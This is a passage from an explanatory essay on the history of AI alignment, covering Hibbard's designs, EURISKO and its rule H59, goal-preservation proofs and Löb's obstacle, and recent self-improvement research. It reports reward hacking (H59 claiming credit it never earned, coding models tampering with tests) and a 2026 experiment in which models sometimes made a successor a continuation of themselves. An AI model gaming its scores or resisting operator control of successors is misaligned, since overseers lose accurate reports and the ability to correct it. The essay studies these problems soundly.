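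The second agent acts, and it has its model of each person grade possible futures between 0 and 1. It passes the grades through a curve that rises more steeply at the bottom, then averages the results. With the curve 3g − g², for example, raising one person's grade g from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.27, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.13. The agent therefore gains more by helping people who are badly off. In his online book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard later justified this with John Rawls's theory of justice.

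The modelled people judge each future by the values they hold when the second agent starts, so the agent can't raise its score by changing what they want. Its designers also fix the list of people at that moment, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. Killing the unhappy wouldn't raise the average as it did in the example of ten people, because the dead stay on the list and their earlier selves grade the future in which they die.

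Hibbard said he couldn't prove that the second agent would avoid all unintended behaviour. Viewing a future is different from living in it, and human values don't satisfy the mathematical conditions for a utility function. He also wanted the agent to update its list of people and their values from time to time, which the existing proofs that an AI would keep its goal didn't cover. He was still confident that the agent wouldn't cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction nearly the lowest grade.

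This is a good reason to expect the agent to reject a plan that visibly ends in extinction, but it gives less protection against a plan with a hidden flaw. The modelled people explore only a short stretch of each future, and the agent searches for the futures they grade highest. Their grades are a far better proxy than smiles, but a strong search could still find the future they most overrate.

Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, described this design as computable in principle but not in practice, so neither an amateur nor anyone else could have built it. The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, nevertheless gave Hibbard's paper on the design its prize for the best safety paper at the 2012 AGI conference. Hibbard saw a form of vindication in *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by AI researcher Stuart Russell, who also wants machines that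 start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from what people do.

Hibbard had come to worry more about politics. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, that he feared an AI that accurately learned the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominated everyone else on their behalf more than one that couldn't learn human values. His own design counts everybody only because its designers chose to include everybody.

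### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, turned Hibbard's charge of contradiction into a general argument. The title refers to a remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus, which Loosemore quotes, that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore called all such scenarios logically incoherent and thought an AI with such a fault would most likely detect it immediately.

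The AI in Marcus's example understands people well enough to overpower them, so it must know that hardly anyone would call life on a drip happy, and that its programmers were trying to describe something else. If it can disregard so much evidence about happiness, Loosemore argued, it should make equally large mistakes about everything else and never become powerful. He favoured designs in which thousands of weak constraints work together, as they do when a person interprets a scene from many small clues. In such a system, everything the AI knew about happiness would weigh against putting people on the drip.

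The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. A pupil may know that her school wants her to understand the subject and still just memorise old exam papers. Yudkowsky had made this point to Hibbard in 2006, when he wrote that the AI "is the code". He meant that the AI doesn't inspect its code from outside and return it for correction if the programmer has made a mistake. An AI that maximises smiles would keep doing so even after learning what its builder meant.

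A builder might try to get round this by making "do what I mean" the goal, but he has to write that goal before the AI is intelligent enough to interpret it. The early version must turn the phrase into something it can compute, and if it gets this wrong, the later version will understand the mistake but have no reason to correct it.

This reply defeats the charge of incoherence, because a system can predict people well and still rank its plans by smiles. Hibbard's 2001 machine, with its hard-wired recogniser, would have been such a system. Loosemore's argument works better as advice to engineers, who should let everything an AI understands influence which plans it accepts. They would have to connect the AI's understanding to its choices and make sure the connection lasts, which Yudkowsky called the "structure" part of the problem.

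### What language models have changed

Large language models can usually work out what an ordinary request means, which no program could do reliably when Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing. If someone asks one how to make an elderly mother happy, it will suggest visits and phone calls, and it can explain why a drug that fixed her face in a smile would not meet the request. Hibbard's comparison with translation has held up well. By learning statistically from large amounts of text, these models have picked up much of what people value without anyone writing it out as rules.

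More computing power and more text have taken machines a long way towards classifying things as people do, a problem Yudkowsky told Hibbard that computing power couldn't solve. A builder can now have a language model judge whether a plan would really make people happy, and use its answer as the score. That score is a much better proxy for happiness than anything available in 2001, and it makes choosing a good goal easier than Yudkowsky suggested.

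But better understanding doesn't refute Yudkowsky's other claim, that an AI doesn't check its goal against its builder's intentions. He had already granted in 2006 that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person. Models that write code sometimes tamper with the tests that score them instead of fixing the program, although they can explain, when asked, that the user wanted a working program. Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the difficulty with strong search either, because the agent may find the one plan in 1,001 that the judge overrates.

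Training by reward also leaves a model's motives unclear. An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sets out several competing predictions. A powerful AI might pursue reward for its own sake, follow a collection of situation-dependent habits learned in training, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these could produce behaviour that scores well in training, so a builder can't tell from the scores which one he has. Further training may change the motives again.

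*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* proposes asking less of AI by building systems that follow instructions safely, mostly without long-term goals of their own. The most important motives in such a system are those that make it reject rogue behaviour, and its other values can contain more errors without causing disaster. Hibbard's machine, by contrast, was to pursue everyone's happiness indefinitely, so any error in its idea of happiness would affect everything it did.

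Suppose the agent examines all 1,001 plans but has a 90% chance of recognising the disastrous one and refusing it. It then causes a disaster 10% of the time instead of every time. That is still ten times as often as the weak agent, which looked at only 10 plans and refused nothing. To match the weak agent's 1%, the agent that examines every plan has to recognise and refuse the disastrous one 99% of the time.

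## EURISKO and the proposal to rebuild it

Hibbard's designs were never built, but Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, had already run a program that altered its own rules. He began planning the program, EURISKO, in 1976 and reported its main results in 1983. Each morning he read its output and repaired what had gone wrong. Lenat was not an amateur, and he had the support of Stanford and Xerox. Amateurs took up the idea in 2009, when a programmer asked the readers of a website to help him rebuild EURISKO. Yudkowsky told them not to.

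### Rules that work on rules

EURISKO grew out of AM, Lenat's doctoral project, which started with concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. AM arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers, but *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of its new concepts that were any good then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets were of little use for numbers, and that a better program would have to find new heuristics as well as new concepts.

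EURISKO stored each concept as a record with named slots (Lenat, 1983). One slot held the concept's worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. In a war game, for example, energy guns began with a worth of 500, which fell to 100 after many simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to them. Each rule was also a record, with slots for its conditions, actions and worth. A rule for improving concepts could therefore work on other rules too.

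The program ran in three nested loops. It chose a topic, such as games, which had an agenda of tasks ranked by priority. It took the top task, checked whether the reasons for doing it still held, and looked for rules that might help. Then it ran those rules one after another until they had nothing more to do or the time ran out. Afterwards it recorded what resources the task had used and what it had produced. A task that failed usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

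A rule called H12 had worked many times, and another rule recommended generalising anything that often worked. EURISKO made a copy of H12 and changed an "and" in its conditions to "or". The copy's conditions were met far more often, but it was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against changing "and" to "or" in a rule's conditions. It followed each new rule only some of the time and recorded the results. In the end it permanently kept the rule against that change and a variant of one other.

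Lenat had also stored the main loop as records, so that EURISKO could improve the way it ran. Its changes to the loop always caused bugs.

### Two tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, fought it against earlier versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. According to Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles.

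The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. A typical opponent brought about 20 ships with huge guns. In the first exchange of fire, the opponent sank 15 of Lenat's ships and lost 5. After four exchanges, Lenat had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. Lenat won the 1981 national tournament without having played the game before.

Housman (1982) drafted changes for the following year in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*. He observed that armoured "rocks" with nuclear missiles had been winning, and proposed dropping repairs and ensuring that every ship could be hit. Lenat won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. He told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

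Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. No sensible naval designer would think of this, but the program worked only from the rulebook.

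Lenat credited himself with 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%. He maintained that neither could have won alone, and that the program had come up with all the innovative designs. Each morning he deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. This correction by trial and error worked, but the conditions were easy. A mistake wasted a night of computing, and EURISKO's records about its users, which covered such things as their profession and patience, gave it no way to stop Lenat from deleting a rule.

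### The rule that took the credit

One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what the rule was doing so well. He watched it and found that whenever another rule produced a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rated a rule partly by the discoveries credited to it, so H59's worth kept rising although it had discovered nothing.

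This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program couldn't change. Another new rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. EURISKO happened to delete that rule among the first, which solved the problem.

Omohundro's chess robot, which adds to its register of wins without playing, cheats because it predicts that doing so will raise its score. H59 arose without any such prediction, from a change to some earlier rule, and EURISKO kept it because its worth went up. A process that only makes changes and keeps those that score well can therefore game a proxy without a plan or any understanding of the scoring. Lenat caught H59 because its score was conspicuous and he could watch what the rule did.

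### A proposal and a warning

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. A programmer in Russia wrote the post because he thought it laughable that nobody had reproduced such an important result in almost thirty years. Lenat had never released the code, and the programmer still could not tell what the main loop looked like after reading Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, so he suggested that the site's readers write an open-source version.

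Yudkowsky replied that this approach led to AGI but not to Friendly AI, and that he was glad the code was unpublished. The proposer asked whether he really believed AI was that easy. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know the space of self-modifying programs very well. He said that if people kept making such programs slightly more impressive, one of them would eventually be a disaster, but he couldn't say how many steps away it was.

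Yudkowsky's reason was that Friendly AI requires precise self-modification, which in turn requires a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying. He expected such a theory to resemble today's probability theory and decision theory but to be more powerful and more general. EURISKO's approach was instead "throwing together whatever works". He considered EURISKO a first step in a dangerous direction, but didn't claim that it had gone far enough to be dangerous itself.

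A change that EURISKO made to its own code shows the difference. Lenat wrote EURISKO in Lisp, which has two tests for sameness. EQUAL checks whether two lists have the same contents, and the faster EQ checks whether they are the same list in memory. Two identical shopping lists on separate sheets of paper would pass EQUAL and fail EQ. EURISKO replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its code to save time. Lenat reported that most substitutions of this kind were bugs, though a few of the program's changes were improvements.

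An ad hoc self-modifier tries the substitution and keeps it if the results look good. If the faster test is wrong in one case out of 100, it has about an 82% chance of passing 20 trials without an error. A precise self-modifier switches only where it can prove that the two tests always agree. Such a proof is possible for a small piece of code with an exact specification. Nobody had a specification for good reasoning or a good goal, and MIRI's later attempts to supply the mathematics also ran into difficulties.

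Imprecision also protects people, but unevenly. If most of a program's changes to itself are bugs, it will break long before it becomes powerful. Lenat compared large programs to structures in unstable equilibrium, where almost any random change does damage. This probably explains much of EURISKO's harmlessness. But lost capability shows up in tests more readily than a spoiled goal, so trial and error would tend to remove the bugs that weaken the program and leave those that corrupt its goal. Evolution worked this way, as one commenter pointed out, and it eventually produced intelligence.

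### The case for going ahead

The proposer's best argument was that nobody could check what Lenat had claimed. EURISKO might have been another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. A commenter called asciilifeform suspected fraud, since nobody but Lenat had seen the code. Others replied that a newcomer was unlikely to beat obsessive Traveller players two years running without help from a program, though the program might only have simulated battles quickly while Lenat did the thinking. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, had already made a similar complaint about AM, which he called a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and why it stopped.

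*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* (2013) proposes a safer way to check. It suggests that the win may reveal more about the game than about EURISKO, because any ordinary search might find the winning fleet if a computer simulated enough battles. If standard methods found a similar fleet, EURISKO would look much less special, without anyone having to rebuild it. This wouldn't test EURISKO's other claimed success, which Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons described in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, but it is a good answer to both sides of the 2009 argument.

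Some readers thought the warning absurd given the state of AI at the time. One pointed to a 2005 paper by leading researchers whose test was a simulated monkey in a five-by-five-square playroom with a light switch and a bell. Another replied that slow visible progress doesn't rule out a jump, since great apes and humans affect the world very differently despite having very similar brains.

Commenters also disagreed about whether unsafe experiments teach anything useful. Inventors flew aeroplanes before anyone could design one from pure theory, and one commenter couldn't think of any major program that had been completely written before it was first run. Asciilifeform compared work on Friendly AI without a working AGI to inventing a safety cut-out before discovering electricity. A commenter who had once favoured such experiments now thought they yielded only clumsy intuitions of the wrong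 kind for a theory of Friendliness. H59 is evidence for the experimenters, because it surprised the man who had designed the scoring system and demonstrated a general problem on a machine where the worst possible result was a wasted night. But it taught people about a failure without giving them a method for preventing it in a stronger system, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the experimenters wanted.

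The warning may also have backfired. One reader wrote that it made him want to take part even more. Yudkowsky replied that this was why he didn't usually point out dangerous paths until somebody proposed taking one.

### One chance in 50,000

A commenter called rwallace argued that discouraging research was itself a danger. He wrote that humanity was living on a single planet with dwindling resources and "everyone in weapon range of everyone else". It would need better technology to survive, and better software to manage its complexity. He imagined a young researcher who might have made a key discovery by rebuilding EURISKO, but took a job at a video game company instead for fear of destroying the world. Another commenter objected that the dangers he described were slow, while AI was a fast one. Rwallace was confident that humanity would still exist in 100 years, but he thought its opportunity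 to secure its future might be gone by then.

A critic then split his argument into six claims, guessed a probability for each and multiplied them.

| Claim | Guess |
|---|---|
| Progress depends on breakthroughs in managing complexity | 0.5 |
| Strongly recursive self-improvement is impossible | 0.9 |
| Human-level AGI is neither dangerous nor possible in the near future | 0.9 |
| Those breakthroughs depend on someone who would work on it | 0.1 |
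| Worries about Friendliness put that person off | 0.01 |
| The period in which science can make the difference is short | 0.05 |

The product is about 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. The arithmetic is right, and the list is useful because it shows how much rwallace had to assume, but the result is a weak estimate of the risk.

Multiplying gives the right answer only if each guess is made assuming the earlier claims are true. For instance, if the breakthrough depended on one kind of researcher, a fear that put off one of them might also put off the others, and 0.01 might be too low. The result is also very sensitive to the three smallest numbers, for which nobody had any data. Tripling each of them raises the answer to about 1 in 1,800. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter suggested that such a risk deserves attention at 1 in 10,000, so this revision alone would make the risk worth looking into.

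The product also covers only one route to disaster. Discouraging research could do harm even if recursive self-improvement were possible, so rwallace's worry does not depend on the second claim. To find the total risk, the critic would have had to add up the risks from every route, whereas each further claim in his chain could only make the product smaller.

The same method makes the danger of a rebuild look negligible too. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the rebuild works, 0.1 that others extend it, 0.01 that an extended version can improve itself without limit, 0.1 that it does so before any other project, and 0.9 that its goal is bad. The product is about 1 in 22,000. These guesses are as arbitrary as the critic's, so the gap between the two results is almost useless for judging which danger is greater. Evidence about a single step would help, such as whether a program like EURISKO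 keeps improving when it has more computing power.

### The code turns up

Some of that evidence is now available. In November 2023, a programmer known as White_Flame was reading Lenat's thesis, in which Lenat invites readers to steal AM and names the files to take. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that searching for those file names led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. The archive held AM, EURISKO and material on Traveller. A password had protected Lenat's files until his death, which LessWrong's wiki dates to August 2023.

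Another programmer, seveno4, then ran EURISKO "with almost no changes", in White_Flame's words, on Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat wrote it for. seveno4's *EURISKO* explains how to run the program but reports no discoveries. Nobody appears to have published a run that reproduces the Traveller fleets or the circuit designs.

The recovered code rebuts the claim that EURISKO never existed, but it doesn't yet show how good the program was. A fair test would be to run it on Traveller without anyone deleting bad rules each morning, as Lenat did, because his judgement isn't in the files. The result could be compared with the 1981 fleet, which a magazine printed. The 1982 fleet would make a harder test because the rules had changed, but Pete, a player who looked for it in *Eurisko and TCS*, couldn't find a listing. Lenat did the Traveller runs on Xerox machines, and the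 version in the Stanford archive may not be the one that won.

Anyone can now run EURISKO, which Yudkowsky was glad to see kept private, and there is no sign that it has hurt anyone. He would have expected this, since the program had already run for 1,300 hours on Traveller without incident. His warning was about the programs people would build from it, and rerunning the old code doesn't test that. It does make it less plausible that EURISKO was already close to runaway growth and lacked only a faster computer, but the evidence is thin until someone runs it for a long time on modern hardware and reports what happens.

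Lenat's paper gives a better reason not to worry, because it reports that EURISKO broke its main loop whenever it tried to improve that loop. A successor that could change its main loop reliably would not have this limit. If its builder still scored rules as Lenat did, he would also need to keep the scoring code out of the program's reach. Lenat did this only after the rule H59 had reached a score of 999.

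## The attempt to prove that a self-modifying AI keeps its goal

Yudkowsky thought that a self-modifying AI should prove each change safe, which EURISKO did not do. Several researchers have tried to work out what such a proof would look like, starting from the idea that an AI will protect its goal, just as Gandhi would refuse the pill.

### What the agent has to get right

Suppose the cleaning robot can rewrite its room counter so that it always reads 1,000. If the robot scores the future by its current rule, the rewrite is worthless because the rooms will still be dirty, but if it scores the future by the counter's future reading, the rewrite is the best plan available. The Gandhi argument therefore works only if the AI uses its present utility function to judge even futures in which that function has changed.

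The robot must also predict correctly what a change will do. Suppose a new planner would clean 14 rooms instead of 12, but might have a fault that stops it from cleaning anything. If the robot puts the chance of a fault at 1%, it expects the new planner to clean 0.99 × 14 = 13.86 rooms on average, and installs it. If the true chance is 20%, the average is only 11.2 rooms, and the robot should have kept the old planner. A robot can therefore keep its goal and still make a change that serves the goal worse, because it misjudged the risk.

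Some proofs of goal preservation avoid this difficulty by assuming an ideal agent. Hibbard showed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that such an agent would never modify itself if it changes only for a strict improvement and nothing in its environment can read or alter its program. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), found that a builder need not add a penalty for self-modification, which would also discourage harmless changes that make the program faster. But an agent that already chooses perfectly has nothing to gain from a rewrite. A real program would rewrite itself because it is not yet good at choosing, and it would have to judge the rewrite with the same imperfect abilities.

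### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, that starts with imperfect software and improves it by proof. One part of the initial program acts in the world using any ordinary learning method. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the rewards and costs, and whatever the builder knows about the environment.

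The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

Suppose a Gödel machine controls the cleaning robot, which cleans 10 rooms an hour. A rewrite would raise this to 12 but take an hour to install. With T hours of work left, the machine has to prove that

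12 × (T − 1) > 10 × T,

which holds only if T is more than 6. The value of leaving the code alone also includes any better rewrite that the searcher would find later, so the machine doesn't grab the first small gain if it would do better to wait. Schmidhuber therefore called each accepted rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the computer's resources.

Gödel had proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepted that his machine would have to pass up improvements it couldn't prove, and that a machine with limited time would also miss those with very long proofs. He thought this shouldn't worry anyone, because people can't do much without a proof either. But programmers improve software every day using tests and experience, so insisting on proof could make the machine miss most of the improvements that a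 human engineer would make.

The axioms are also hard to supply, because nobody has described a house with children and a cat as exactly as a manual can describe a processor. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input is "11". The machine could reason flawlessly about that rule and keep it through every rewrite, even if the input no longer had anything to do with what its builder wanted. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues counted Gödel machines among the "theoretical toy systems" that researchers might gradually extend to less idealised cases.

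### Löb's obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves a successor similar to itself, which approves another, and so on, like identical tiles across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most natural design for such an agent fails.

Suppose a parent agent and its successor both reason in the same formal system T. Let G be the statement that the goal is achieved. Each agent takes an action b only after proving b → G, which means "if I do b, the goal is achieved". The symbol □ before a statement means that T proves it.

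The parent has to prove that building the successor will achieve the goal. It can't simply check all the successor's actions in advance, because a more capable successor will choose actions that the parent wouldn't have thought of. It knows only that the successor will have a proof for whatever it does, so for any such action, □(b → G) is true. To get from there to the goal, the parent needs

□(b → G) → (b → G),

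or "if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b does achieve the goal". This looks harmless, since the parent relies on T for its own decisions.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. According to the theorem, if T proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in T, then φ is true") for some statement φ, then T also proves φ. If the parent could prove the line above for every action, T would therefore prove that every action achieves the goal, including setting fire to the house.

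The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T can prove each of the following lines.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). This is how logicians construct ψ.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). If T proves ψ, it also proves what ψ is equivalent to.
3. □ψ → □□ψ. If T proves ψ, it can check the proof and so prove that ψ is provable.
4. □ψ → □φ. This combines lines 2 and 3.
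5. □ψ → φ. This follows from line 4 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
6. ψ. By line 1, line 5 is equivalent to ψ.
7. □ψ. T has just proved ψ, so it can also prove that ψ is provable.
8. φ. This follows from lines 5 and 7.

These lines don't depend on what φ means. If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to T proving its own consistency, and the conclusion is that T proves 0 = 1.

The difficulty arises whether or not anything about the successor is suspicious. The mathematician Nik Weaver pointed out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that an agent can't affirm even the reasoning it used before the modification. A robot that wanted to build an exact copy of itself would have the same trouble. It could adopt a faster sorting routine without this trouble, because it could prove directly that the new routine gives the same output as the old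 one.

A similar problem affects agents that reason about what they know instead of what they can prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which many models in game theory and computer science use, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like ψ. The paper offers two logics that avoid this, but any such logic must drop one of the ordinary principles used in the eight lines.

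### What the escapes cost

The parent can reason in a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but that successor can't approve another that uses T₀. An agent that starts 100 levels above T₀ can approve 100 generations. It would need a million levels for the million code changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined, and each version would reason in a weaker system than the one before.

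Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning. They described the underlying puzzle as only partly solved, and they had no satisfactory rule for agents that reason with probabilities.

MIRI's researchers showed that too much trust also causes trouble, using an example they called the procrastination paradox. In it, an agent's goal is that somebody presses a button on some day. On Monday it can prove that Tuesday's version will make sure of this, so it does not press the button. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and nobody ever presses the button.

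Weaver discussed a more modest arrangement, in which the successor takes no actions and only proves theorems for the parent. The parent can then check each proof itself and doesn't need to trust proofs in general. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean forbidding it to change certain parts of its code. Lenat similarly prevented EURISKO from changing part of its own code, and Ben Goertzel's GOLEM design also keeps some components fixed. The fixed part can't improve and has to approve every action, but this is less of a handicap than it sounds, because checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one.

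### From proof to probability

An agent that reasons in probabilities doesn't need to be certain that its successor's conclusions are true. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for this kind of reasoning. But ordinary probability theory assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. An agent that knew all of these consequences could work out exactly what its successor would do, so it wouldn't need to trust the successor's reasoning.

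*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, addresses this with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has proved yet, including statements about its own future probabilities. The probabilities are prices in an imagined market where simple programs bet on the statements. A share in "the trillionth digit of π is 7" pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a sensible price before anyone has calculated the digit is about 10 cents. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an easily computed strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount. However, it is far too slow to use, and its early prices can be almost anything.

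Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, return to the original question for agents that maximise expected utility. In their narrow definition, one agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it would not modify the other when given the chance.

The simplest theorem is about an agent that decides at the start how it will respond to every possible observation. A robot that could rewire itself to turn left on Tuesdays could instead plan to turn left on Tuesdays. If its reward depends only on its behaviour and not on its wiring, rewiring gains it nothing. The proof is only a few lines long, but this agent makes all its decisions at once, so it never has to trust the judgement of a later self.

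An agent that chooses one response at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose someone offers it a red and a green button, wipes its memory and offers them again. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the chance that it presses red on the other occasion is q, then it expects 5q dollars from red and 10 × (1 − q) dollars from green. It therefore presses red whenever q is more than two thirds, although pressing green both times would earn twice as much. The agent would gain by rewriting itself to press green.

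The main theorem assumes there are no such traps. The agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself, and it needs to know only the rule that will choose its later actions, not the actions themselves. But the theorem covers only modifications that change a single response and don't trigger another modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice to be at least as high as it would if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

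A note on a personal website, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate is off by at most ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. The agent would still have to learn well enough that ε shrinks to zero for every change it might make.

These results are about whether an agent keeps its way of making decisions, and they apply whether its utility function is good or bad. Demski and colleagues write that such theorems "have a long way to go" before they give significant practical advice. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, he next wants to know when one logical inductor should trust another. The first represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the second represents the progress of an AI.

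### When the goal's terms disappear

All of these proofs assume that the utility function still has a meaning after the agent learns more. In a 2011 paper on what he called ontological crises, Peter de Blanc, then working with the Singularity Institute, described how this assumption could fail. An agent defines its goal in terms of the things in its model of the world, and if it adopts a better model, that model may not contain those things. He argued that the agent would then need a definite procedure for translating its goal into the new model, and he tried some candidate procedures on small examples.

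The cleaning robot's goal can refer to rooms because its floor map marks 12 of them. Suppose it replaces the map with a detailed scan that contains only surfaces, distances and dirt. It now needs a rule for finding rooms in the scan. "A space with walls all round" and "an area of floor with its own use" might both give 12 rooms in this house, but in an open-plan flat the first might give 1 and the second 4. Under the first rule, a robot that could move partitions would also raise its score by dividing rooms in half.

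The robot can't use Gandhi's argument to choose between these rules. It never had to distinguish them under its old goal, so that goal gives it no reason to reject either one. It could adopt the walls rule without detecting a mistake.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, imagines an AI whose goal has no good translation. The AI is meant to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark suspects that the goal "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" could also turn out to be undefined. He thinks only physical goals, such as maximising entropy, are certain to stay well defined, and he sees no reason to expect any of those to be good for people.

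Tegmark may be asking for more rigour than a workable goal needs. People once thought water was an element, and they still wanted to drink it after learning that it is a compound. Most improvements to a world model are probably more like that than like the discovery about souls. Tegmark also takes contraception as a sign that an AI might come to find its goal banal, but people who use contraception are following their own desires.

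The problem remains open in the newer theory. In *Coherent Care*, Demski writes that he wants to understand agents whose basic concepts change, because this seems important for trust between people and AIs, but his 2025 theorems don't cover such agents.

### Trained networks

A more basic objection is that these theorems can't be applied to today's AI systems. The proofs start from a goal and a decision rule that somebody has written down. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no part of it is labelled as the utility function. Nobody knows how to write "this model cares about people" as a statement about those numbers, so nobody can try to prove it.

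Training can also change a network's goals without the network choosing the change, just as somebody could put the drug in Gandhi's water even if he refused the pill.

Programs that improve themselves today mostly do so by testing. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describes coding agents that edit their own software without requiring proofs, producing a family tree of modified versions. The researchers found that an agent's score on programming tests is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. For instance, a version that scores 60% may have descendants that average 55%, while one that scores 50% has descendants that average 65%. They therefore choose which version to develop further based on its whole line of descendants. This is a better search than EURISKO's, but it still selects for what the tests measure.

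Correction may also become harder as such a system changes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent which freely enlarges the range of rules it can learn may reach a point where a limited number of corrections no longer generalises. Suppose an agent is choosing among 16 possible rules, and each correction eliminates half of those remaining. Four corrections leave one rule. If the agent rewrites itself so that it can choose among about a million rules, it needs 20 corrections. After only four, about 65,000 rules would still fit everything it had been told.

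Researchers have also used language models to study trust in successors by experiment. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models had to decide what to do with a successor they were developing. They handed it to the human operator 96% of the time and made it a continuation of themselves 4% of the time. After being trained to identify with their goals, they made it a continuation 44% of the time. Models that had learned to identify with their own weights, which a successor wouldn't share, still gave it to the operator 85% of the time.

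These were choices in an experiment, and a model in charge of real training might behave differently. The Gandhi argument predicts that an ideal agent would protect its goal uniformly, but how much these models tried to carry themselves forward depended on what they had been trained to think they were. A builder who wants to be able to correct mistakes should prefer the 96%, even though a model that hands over its successor does less to preserve its own goal.

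The October 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* treats as an open question how the formal requirements carry over to language models that repeatedly revise how they improve themselves. Whenever the improvement process changes, somebody has to recheck any guarantee that applied to the old one. Demski is more hopeful and thinks the mathematics could eventually yield advice for engineers who work on language models, though it hasn't yet.

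### MIRI changes course

MIRI made this mathematics its main work from about 2013. In 2017 it added a new line of research and kept most of it private. At the end of 2020 it reported that this newer research had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team, which had continued the mathematical work, left the same year. The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares is part of MIRI's public communication work.

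MIRI's decision was a judgement about time, so it doesn't show that the mathematics was wrong or that nobody could finish it. But it gives an amateur less reason to expect an answer in MIRI's papers. The people who knew this work best, with paid staff and more than a decade to do it, didn't think it had produced a method for building a safe AI.

### What an amateur could use

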